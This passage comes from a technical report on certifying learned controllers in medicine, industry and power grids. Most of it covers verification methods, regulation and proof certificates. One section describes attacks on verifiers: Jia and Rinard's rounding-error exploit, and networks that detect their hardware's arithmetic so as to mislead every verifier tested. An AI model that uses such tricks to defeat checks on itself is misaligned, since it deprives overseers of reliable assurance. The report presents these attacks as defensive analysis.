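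The printed proof has a smaller gap, which is that it counts only the doses the network gives and omits any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. Adding a term for that drug would repair the proof if the drug's concentration is falling. If the patient took a tablet just before treatment started, the tablet's contribution may still be rising, and the condition no longer ensures that the limit holds. Sirman and colleagues also say that adding up the doses overestimates the total concentration, but in their model the sum is exact because elimination is proportional to concentration, so it provides no extra safety margin.

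The training data came from 50 simulated patients, treated for 24 days according to a hand-written rule, and no real patients were involved. Sirman and colleagues wanted only to show that a network could pass the proof, so they did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. The theorem sets no minimum dose, so a network that gave almost no antibiotic would also pass.

### The AI Clinician and its four hazards

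The right treatment target is uncertain in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that no single blood pressure target suits everyone and that the best balance between the two treatments is still disputed.

Researchers at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It assigns each patient to one of 750 states for every four-hour period and recommends doses for that state.

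Since nobody could specify the correct dose, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four decisions that clinical experts considered hazardous. They counted how often these decisions appeared in the patient records:

| Hazardous decision | Times a patient was at risk | Share in which clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
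| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Clinicians made a hazardous decision at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points in the records, or 2.2 per cent, and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. The AI did better on three of the four hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant.

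Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. It made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12 per cent fewer than the number of hazardous decisions clinicians made and about 6 per cent fewer than the original system's hazardous recommendations. This modest improvement shows that a penalty in the reward does not guarantee that the system will avoid hazardous decisions.

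The four rules are simple enough for a runtime check to enforce. The AI Clinician chooses from 25 combinations of doses, and a program could remove the hazardous ones before each choice. But a combination that the rules treat as hazardous may be correct for a particular patient. Festor and colleagues note, for example, that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure unusually high after certain brain haemorrhages. A warning may therefore be better than a ban when the system only advises a doctor.

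The comparison with clinicians is probably biased in the AI's favour because, despite efforts to exclude them, the records include some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had left untreated. The study used only past records, so no patient was treated on the AI's recommendations. It also did not measure whether the hazardous decisions led to worse outcomes.

It did estimate each strategy's value, at 0 for clinicians, 99.5 for the original system and 90 for the retrained one. In the original design, survival scores 100 points and death scores minus 100, so a value of 99.5 would mean only about one patient in 400 dies. That is hard to believe for a disease that kills more than 40 per cent of hospital patients once it has progressed to septic shock.

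### What a US change control plan permits

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to apply again. A 2022 law allows manufacturers to include a *predetermined change control plan* in their application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

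The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. The agency had explained the three parts of a plan in a webinar that January, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and states whether it will happen automatically or by hand, and on all devices or only at particular sites.
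- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the system, and release the update. It includes the results the new version has to achieve.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Changes must be specific and testable, and keep the device within its intended use. Healthcare Dive describes an FDA example in which software raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while detecting at least as many unstable patients as before.

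Suppose the plan requires the software to detect at least 90 per cent of cases. In a test on 300 cases, the retrained version detects 276, or 92 per cent, and false alarms fall from ten a day to seven. The manufacturer can release the update, tell users about it and revise the label without a new application. If the new version detects only 264 cases, or 88 per cent, the plan doesn't cover its release, even though it lists the retraining.

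The manufacturer would need to submit a new application if it wanted the software to predict instability before it begins, however well the software performed in tests. The plan does not cover this change because the authorised version only detects instability once it has begun.

A plan also needs to account for chance. With 276 detections in 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 88 or 89 per cent. Before seeing the results, the manufacturer should say whether the protocol requires 92 per cent in the test or good evidence that the true rate is at least 90 per cent.

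Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. If each version could be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points. The FDA therefore wants the impact assessment to compare each modified version with the original device.

Manufacturers have already used such plans. Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, received an update under a plan that the FDA had approved along with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

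But few manufacturers use the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Public documents for 72 per cent of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a way of notifying users.

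Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unidentified. Uptake may be low partly because the FDA didn't issue final guidance until December 2024. Some manufacturers may also have no significant changes in mind, and others may be unable to describe theirs far enough in advance.

### Whether any authorised device learns in service

An authorised plan doesn't necessarily mean that a device learns after deployment. Fibresolve's model, for example, stays fixed between updates.

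According to Healthcare Dive, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said in November 2024 that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI devices, which keep learning while in use. The FDA has not clearly confirmed or withdrawn that statement since, so it is unclear whether it is still true. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising medical AI, says that devices on the market are "generally locked" after authorisation, which suggests that little has changed, although "generally" allows for exceptions.

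In its January 2025 webinar, the FDA said its guidance also covers devices that update their models automatically. It recommends that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic changes and discuss them with the agency before applying. But a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning", as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* puts it.

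For an adaptive insulin pump, one boundary might be a range of doses that the learning algorithm can never go outside, which resembles a fixed runtime check. Another might be a test that each new version has to pass before it controls the pump, which would verify every update. Both would still depend on a model of the patient.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, may need different rules. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments by 19 October. One idea in the paper is to assess such a device somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first testing its competence and then confirming it in clinical use.

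### The European position

In the European Union, updates fall under two laws whose requirements don't fully align. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, an update to a learned model may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to leave their models unchanged.

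The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, except for changes that the manufacturer defined and documented in the original assessment. This exception works much like a US change control plan. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a manufacturer has to define these changes. The two laws also use different concepts of a major change, so an update that is exempt under the AI Act could still require a new assessment under the device law.

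Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

A reform proposed in December 2025 would add change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. Until it becomes law, manufacturers can't rely on such a plan to avoid a new assessment under that regulation. Even then, a plan would cover only changes they can foresee when they apply, which is a serious restriction for a system that keeps learning from new patients.

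## Approval in industrial automation: plants, machines and power grids

Operators can bring most chemical plants to a safe standstill by closing valves and cutting off heat, whereas turning off an insulin pump doesn't remove the insulin already in the body. Plants have relied on safe shutdown for decades, and it makes them one of the easier places to use a learned controller.

### Separate systems for running a plant and stopping it

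A process plant normally has a control system and a *safety instrumented system* (SIS). The control system adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep the product within specification and the costs down. The SIS acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, closing valves or cutting power to stop the process. In a strict design, the SIS has its own sensors, computer and valves, and no command from the control system can prevent a shutdown. Unlike the runtime check on the water tank, the SIS responds only to measurements of the plant, not to the controller's proposed actions.

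Engineers set the limit from what the equipment can physically do. Suppose a vessel may burst above 15 bar, the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar a second, and the SIS needs four seconds to relieve it. The SIS must then act at 13 bar or below. The calculation doesn't involve the controller, so the limit is the same whether an experienced operator, a conventional program or a neural network runs the plant.

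Under IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, engineers may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it meets the standard's safety requirements. If the control system fails at that rate and the safety instrumented system (SIS) fails to act on one demand in 200 (integrity level 2), an accident happens about once in 2,300 years. The figure would be the same for a learned controller that fails dangerously once in 11 years, even if nobody could explain its decisions.

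### Where the separation fails

As with a car's two sensing systems, the calculation is valid only if the controller and the SIS fail independently, which they don't if they share a sensor. In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation column, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the level sensor showed about 8 feet and falling when the liquid stood at 158 feet. A learned controller relying on that sensor could have kept filling the column, and an SIS connected to the same sensor would not have tripped. A second sensor is useful only if someone tests it, since a separate high-level alarm at Texas City also failed.

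Frequent trips also weaken the protection. Suppose the SIS develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the SIS is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, which gives a figure like one failure in 200 demands. But if a learned controller forces a shutdown every week, the next demand comes within days of any fault, before the annual test can find it. Nearly every fault would then cause an accident, about once in 100 years instead of once in 2,300. Repeated shutdowns also strain equipment and tempt staff to disable the trip. A plant that adopts a learned controller should therefore compare the number of trips before and after.

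An SIS also protects only against hazards that engineers identified in advance. Butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, can form a solid polymer in stagnant pipes and eventually split them. This caused explosions at a plant in Port Neches, Texas, in 2019. A controller that kept one line almost closed to save steam might let the polymer build up without pushing any level or pressure to its trip point. Engineers would have to repeat the hazard study for the learned controller, asking which unusual valve positions it could hold for weeks.

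### Four years at a Japanese chemical plant

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control equipment, announced that a policy learned by trial and error had controlled a distillation column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The company called this a world first, based on its own survey. The column, at a Yokkaichi plant then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points.

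Much of the ENEOS chemical plant already ran automatically, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa. The operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Changes in the weather made this difficult.

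The companies gave the policy control in stages:

1. It learned on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers compared its decisions with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted.
4. It then set the valves directly, within rule-based limits.

An ENEOS manager told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed in place, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

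Operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff now see these unexpected movements as a way to learn new techniques. The movements are also a reason to revisit the hazard study, which may have assumed that people would choose the valve positions.

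ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, including regular shutdowns for maintenance, and the company reported no problems caused by the model. Yokogawa (2023) also claims that steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions fell by 40 per cent compared with manual control. A footnote limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it doesn't cover the whole plant. Neither claim is accompanied by an independent measurement.

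The company's accounts also differ on what happened after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but in either case the 35-day trial tested an earlier version.

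Four years is about 35,000 hours. If the absence of problems means that the AI never made a shutdown necessary, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one dangerous failure in 11,700 hours, or 16 months. This is too little evidence to show that the AI fails as rarely as once in 100,000 hours, the rate engineers may assume for an ordinary control system. But if the SIS fails once in 200 demands, even one dangerous failure by the AI every 16 months would lead to an accident only about once in 270 years. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the shutdown equipment. Yokogawa does not report how often the rule-based limits or the interlocks had to intervene, which would be the most useful evidence about the AI itself.

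### CERN's cooling towers

Plant operators may still want proof about the controller, because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses cooling towers to remove heat from the equipment around its Large Hadron Collider. Each tower can blow air through the falling water with a fan (ventilation), spray the water with the fan off (showering), or send the water past the tower (bypass). The controller must choose the mode and fan speed that keep the water within strict temperature limits while using the least energy.

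A conventional optimiser can calculate this, but it needs more memory and computing power than is easily available on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs most industrial equipment. CERN's engineers therefore trained a small neural network to imitate the optimiser. The network takes three temperatures as inputs and has four hidden layers of eight units each.

*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) checked six properties of a preliminary version. The main tool was PLCverif, a CERN program that translates PLC code into a mathematical model and searches it for violations.

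| Question | Answer | Time with PLCverif |
|---|---|---|
| Can the network select each mode? | Yes | 82 minutes on average |
| Can it produce fan speeds in each of four ranges? | Yes | 103 minutes on average |
| In ventilation mode, does the fan always run at 60 to 100 per cent? | No | 41 minutes |
| Does it stay in ventilation mode if all temperatures rise? | No | 2 minutes |
| Can a number in the last step overflow? | No | 11 seconds |
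| Does the mode stay the same after a small change in the inputs? | No | 59 minutes |

The third and fourth answers reveal real faults. The team replayed a counterexample for the fan speed in a simulator from Siemens, which makes the PLC, and the fault occurred there too. The last answer is less worrying, because a network that uses more than one mode has to switch somewhere. The counterexamples show engineers where the network switches, so they can judge whether those boundaries make sense.

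Like DFKI's pendulum formula, the code printed in the paper contains a specification error. The line for the fan-speed property lacks a "not", so it requires the fan to run outside its permitted range, and a correct network would violate it. The simulator run is therefore better evidence of the fault than the verifier's answer to that line. A second person should check each formal property against the original requirement before anyone relies on a proof of it.

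The fastest way to check all six properties was to try every input. With temperatures rounded to a tenth of a degree and limited to their normal ranges, there are only 273,921 combinations. Testing them took 288 seconds, while PLCverif needed nearly 13 hours in total. But exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical with more inputs, since a fourth input with 100 possible values would increase the time to eight hours, and a fifth to 33 days. nnenum, a specialised neural network verifier, took less than a second per property. However, it accepts only networks with one output and couldn't handle the network's last step, so the team had to split the network, remove that step and give up on three of the properties.

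Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left the closed loop for later work. Even a network with all six properties could switch the fan on and off every few minutes as the water cooled slightly and warmed up again. According to the CERN slides *BE ICS activities*, the network was not yet in use. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review presented in 2025, Fink, Adiego and colleagues conclude that no single method covers all the laboratory's needs. Tools like PLCverif can express complicated requirements about behaviour over time but scale poorly, while the fastest network verifiers do not account for the plant.

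### What the safety standards say about AI

Using a neural network inside the safety instrumented system (SIS) would be much harder to justify, because no other system would be there to catch its errors. The second edition of IEC 61508 (2010), the standard from which IEC 61511 derives, lists the use of AI to correct faults as not recommended at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Developers may still use it, but they have to explain why.

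Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 doesn't consider neural networks in safety instrumented systems at all, and there is no sign that it has since been revised to do so. A manufacturer could still argue that a network meets the standard's general requirements, but those requirements assume that engineers can specify and review the software in the usual way. For now, plant operators can get approval much more easily if they confine machine learning to the controller.

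The most direct guidance is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The Yokkaichi plant is an example of conventional protection around an AI controller.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would provide the missing evidence. No such methods are known for Class III. The CERN network might qualify for Class II, since engineers can test its whole input grid, while a large vision network would be harder to place. The classes help manufacturers and assessors agree on what evidence is missing, but TR 5469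 doesn't set a pass mark.

It can't, because a technical report contains advice rather than requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. A successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements in its first part, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024. According to the ISO/IEC project record, comments on a draft of the third part, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026, so at least that part was still unfinished in the spring.

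### Machines under European law

Factory robots often work so close to people that a slow shutdown would not protect them. If a camera system that has learned to recognise people stops the robot's arm when someone comes near, it is a safety component, and European law will treat it more strictly than the software that plans the arm's movements.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. For six categories of product, manufacturers will need an outside body to assess the product and can't simply declare that it complies. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning as one of these categories. Machines with such a system built in are another.

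The phrase "self-evolving" could mean only systems that continue to learn in service, in which case a camera network with frozen weights would not need the outside assessment. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the phrase more broadly, to include behaviour learned in training before release. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading, but that reading also fits the purpose of the rule, because a frozen network can overlook a person just as a changing one can. Until an authority settles the question, a manufacturer would be wise to plan for an outside assessment.

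For systems that learn in service, the regulation requires the manufacturer to fix the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The camera system could therefore learn to recognise a new type of work clothing, but not to let the arm come closer to people than the manufacturer intended. Showing that retraining never lets the arm come too close would require one of the methods for keeping a guarantee after the system changes.

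In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the AI Act's duties for medical devices, exempted machinery from most of the AI Act so that manufacturers don't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

That leaves more than 18 months in which outside assessment is compulsory but the detailed AI requirements may not exist. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation yet, although its general safety requirements apply in full. Assessors will have to use their own judgement, so two of them might reach different conclusions about the same camera.

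According to the introduction to the amending law, a system meant only to optimise performance doesn't perform a safety function. Software that shortens the arm's path to save electricity would therefore fall under the more lenient rules, and the camera under the stricter ones. This is reasonable as long as the camera can stop the arm from any speed the planning software might set. If a faster path means a longer stopping distance, the camera's assessor must also consider the planning software.

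### Power grids, where shutting down is part of the danger

Grids also have automatic protection in the form of relays, which disconnect a power line that carries too much current. But the power then flows through other lines, which may become overloaded in turn. In August 2003, a cascade of this kind cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A learned system that plans how much each power station produces therefore has to keep the lines within their limits rather than rely on the relays.

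Grid operators repeatedly solve the *optimal power flow* problem, which means finding the cheapest combination of power stations that meets demand without overloading any line. A neural network can approximate the solution much faster than a conventional program can calculate it, but it makes small errors. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues calculated the worst violation of the grid's limits that these errors could cause over a range of demand. They expressed the neural network and the grid as linear equations, with yes-or-no variables for the ReLUs, and searched for the demand that produced this violation.

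A small example shows how this works. A town gets cheap power over a line with a limit of 100 megawatts and the rest from an expensive local generator. If demand is d, the line should carry d − ReLU(d − 100). Suppose training produces this instead:

flow = d − 0.9 × ReLU(d − 101)

For demand d between 60 and 101 megawatts, the ReLU is inactive and the flow is at most 101. Above 101, the flow is 0.1d + 90.9, which rises to 105.9 at the highest demand of 150. The worst overload is therefore exactly 5.9 megawatts.

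Random tests would come close to this figure because the town has only one demand, but a national grid has hundreds. If the worst case needs 20 independent demands to be in the top tenth of their ranges at once, a random test would find it once in 10²⁰ attempts. On test grids with up to 300 junctions, Venzke and colleagues found that the guaranteed worst case could be about ten times as large as the worst error found by sampling. The worst cases lay at the edges of the training range, as in the town. Training the networks on a wider range of demand than they would meet in use reduced the worst-case errors.

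An operator can use the bound to decide how much spare capacity to leave. In the town, the operator could retrain the network to aim for 94 megawatts instead of 100, but would then have to re-verify it and would lose some cheap power. A runtime check could also calculate the flow on every line and replace any schedule that breaks a limit. This check is much quicker than finding the cheapest schedule. But the linear equations in the study leave out voltage, so a schedule could respect every line limit in the model and still leave the voltage in part of the real grid too low for the equipment connected there.

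## Judging a certificate that a system issues for its own decision

Solutions to many problems, such as scheduling power stations, are much easier to check than to find, so people can rely on a decision without having to trust the system that made it. The system attaches evidence to its decision, called a certificate, and a separate program, the checker, tests whether the certificate proves the claim about the decision. DFKI's statement that a robot can "mathematically verify its decisions" is useful to an outsider only if the robot provides such a certificate.

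### Answers that come with evidence

Suppose an engineer wants to assign one of two radio frequencies to each transmitter in a set, so that neighbouring transmitters never share one. Mathematically, this means colouring a graph with two colours so that linked points always differ. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no to whether this is possible, and she can't easily tell whether a bug has affected the answer.

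*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that decides whether two colours are enough and supplies evidence for either answer. If they are enough, it supplies the colouring, and a checker confirms that every pair of neighbours differs. If they aren't, it supplies an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of transmitters, such as A–B–C–A. Colours have to alternate around the loop, so if A is red, B must be green and C red, but C and A are neighbours. The checker only has to confirm that the links exist and that their number is odd.

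The engineer needs to understand why an odd cycle rules out two colours, but not why every graph that can't be two-coloured contains one, or how the program found the cycle.

The approach owes much to a bug in LEDA, a library of graph algorithms. LEDA included a program that tests whether a graph can be drawn on a flat page without crossing lines. In 1993, a researcher sent LEDA's developers a graph that the program had rejected, together with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct, but its implementation had a bug that took days to find. The developers then changed the program so that, whenever it rejected a graph, it also output a pattern within the graph that cannot be drawn without crossings. Their first version was much slower than the original, and it took them some time to develop one that was as fast.

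*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that when a checker is used, an error goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong answer and the checker also accepts an invalid certificate. Checkers are usually short, so engineers can often prove them correct even when the main program is too complicated to verify. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a method for doing this.

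The checker also has to read the problem from the user's own records. If the program dropped a link while loading the list of transmitters, its colouring may be valid for the shortened list, and a checker that used that list would accept it.

For many learned decisions, nobody knows what a certificate would look like. An odd cycle proves that a graph can't be coloured with two colours so that neighbours differ, but there is no similar proof for a car camera network's report that the road is empty, because nobody can specify exactly which images contain a pedestrian. The car can certify that its path stays two metres from every object on a list, but not that the list is complete.

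### Code that arrives with a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula applied the idea to whole programs. One of his examples is a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network traffic an application wants. It runs fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a mistake could crash the computer. His procedure has four steps:

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of the memory a program may read.
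2. The supplier delivers the program with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the delivered code what has to be proved, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs without further checks.

Step 3 prevents anyone from using a valid proof to get a different program accepted when that program violates the policy. If someone alters the code, the statement to be proved usually changes, and the old proof no longer fits. In the rare cases where it still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy. The owner therefore doesn't need to know who the supplier is. Necula's filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters written in a restricted language and interpreted and checked by the operating system as they ran.

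A learned controller could take the supplier's place, with a plant operator as the owner. The operator would no longer have to trust the training data, the training algorithm or the weights, but would still have to trust the checker, the safety property and the environment model. The property may be too weak, just as a packet filter can obey the memory policy and still discard every message. The environment model is a bigger problem for the operator than the processor model was for Necula, because manufacturers publish what each processor instruction does, while nobody can describe a patient or a road junction as exactly.

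### Certificates from neural network verifiers

An outsider can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but needs further evidence to check a verifier's report that none exists. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues made Marabou, the verifier used for the antibiotic proof, record this evidence.

The two-case proof for the small network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) shows what such a certificate contains. For each case, it derives a contradiction from the assumption that y exceeds 1.5. With inputs between 0 and 1 and x₁ at least x₂, for example:

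1.5 < y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 − 0 = 1

This is impossible, so no input in this case breaks the property. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped.

In a larger network, each case has many linear constraints, and the certificate lists a multiplier for each one. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds up the results and confirms that the constraints contradict each other. A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no common solution. Finding them takes an optimisation program, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), a checker can use exact fractions, and its work grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints.

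The number of cases can still be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that every split in the verifier's search becomes a split in the proof. Isac and colleagues checked 180 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and Marabou reported no counterexample for 113 of them. The certificates for these 113 properties contained more than 1.46 million cases, or about 13,000 per property. Recording the certificates added only 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than finding it.

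The number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). A better proof format is unlikely to solve this in general. Isac and colleagues point out that short proofs for every true property would imply that NP equals coNP. This is still an open question, but most computer scientists expect that they are not equal.

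The checker rejected 77 of the 1.46 million cases, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. A more exact solver, cvc5, then confirmed Marabou's conclusion in all 77, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Although 99.995 per cent of the cases passed the checker, the failures affected 16 of the 113 certificates, or 14 per cent. A certificate with even one failed case doesn't prove its property, so these 16 were incomplete until cvc5 confirmed the rejected cases.

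Marabou also simplifies each problem before it starts recording, and the certificate doesn't cover this step. A mistake there could produce a valid certificate for a slightly different problem.

The checker can also contain bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's certificates that is written and proved correct in the theorem prover Imandra. Users then have to trust Imandra. The chain of checks always ends at some program that people trust because it is small, or because many others have used it and looked for faults.

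### Verifiers that were wrong

Verifiers without checkable proofs have made serious mistakes. In the 2023 competition for these tools, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in one group of image networks, and no other tool could find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result was unsound because of problems with an outside solver that Marabou used.

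Zhou and colleagues built a test with known answers, using 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify the planted inputs but classify nearby ones correctly, so that the usual quick searches would find nothing and a verifier would have to attempt a real proof. A verifier that reports success on a property with a planted counterexample has a bug. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of such problems. A tool that passes may still have faults that these networks don't trigger.

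Rounding causes another kind of error. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a computer rounds 100,000,000 + 1 back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 1. Doing the subtraction before the addition gives the right answer. A verifier that treats arithmetic as exact therefore analyses a slightly different function from the one the computer runs.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to construct an attack. They changed the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just prove that no small alteration would change the network's answer. They then took the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the answer and adjusted its pixels at random, by at most two ten-millionths at a time, until rounding error changed the answer. The verifier had proved that no such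 images existed. Software for different processors rounds differently, so each version of the same network needed its own images.

Engineers could probably deal with this in an honestly trained network by requiring a margin well above the possible rounding error, but a margin doesn't help against a malicious supplier. If a network computes the sum above and multiplies the result by 1,000, its exact output is 1,000 but the computer may produce 0. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier in the study. This is a particular concern when one system supplies both the network and the certificate.

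A certificate for a single decision is less exposed to this attack than one for a whole network. The checker can test the number that the network sent to the valve or motor, after all rounding, so it doesn't matter how the network calculated it.

When a proof has to cover the network, *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network once in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The same definition is used to run and analyse the network, and Lean checks outside verifiers' certificates against it. Without this shared definition, a small change during conversion, such as a different way of filling in the edges of an image, can leave a valid certificate attached to the wrong computation. The proof still does not cover TorchLean's fast routines for graphics processors, which the system explicitly marks as assumptions.

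### What a formal system can't prove about itself

People write and approve the checkers described so far. Two theorems of logic show that a system cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, so someone else still has to vouch for them.

Let F be a formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check) that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Write □P for "F proves P". Proofs are strings of symbols and checking them is a calculation, so we can translate □P into a statement about numbers and use F to reason about it.

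Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that if F is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The formula for F's consistency is ¬□(0 = 1), which says that F never proves 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. If F proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then F already proves P:

□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a sentence S that F can show to be equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. The argument then runs as follows:

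1. Assume that F proves □P → P.
2. If S is provable, then F proves both □S and □S → P, and therefore P. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
3. Together with the assumption, this means that F proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so F proves S.
5. Once F has proved S, it can also prove □S. By step 3, it proves P.

If F could prove □P → P for every statement P, meaning that whatever it proves is true, it could prove this when P is 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove 0 = 1. So only an inconsistent system can prove that all its proofs are reliable, and that proof is worthless because an inconsistent system proves everything.

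Neither theorem stops a system from certifying a single decision. The certificate for the water tank proves that the level stays below 10 metres for the next three minutes, and F can prove this without proving anything about its own reliability. Löb's theorem even allows F to prove □P → P for this statement P, because F can prove P.

The outsider still needs a reason to believe that F is consistent, and a proof in F can't provide one. A stronger system can prove F consistent, but then the outsider needs a reason to believe that the stronger system is consistent. For certificates that use addition and comparison, the doubt is negligible, and a worn valve is much more likely to cause a flood than an inconsistency in F. Mathematicians have relied on the usual axioms of arithmetic for more than a century without finding a contradiction.

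### A system that approves its own successor

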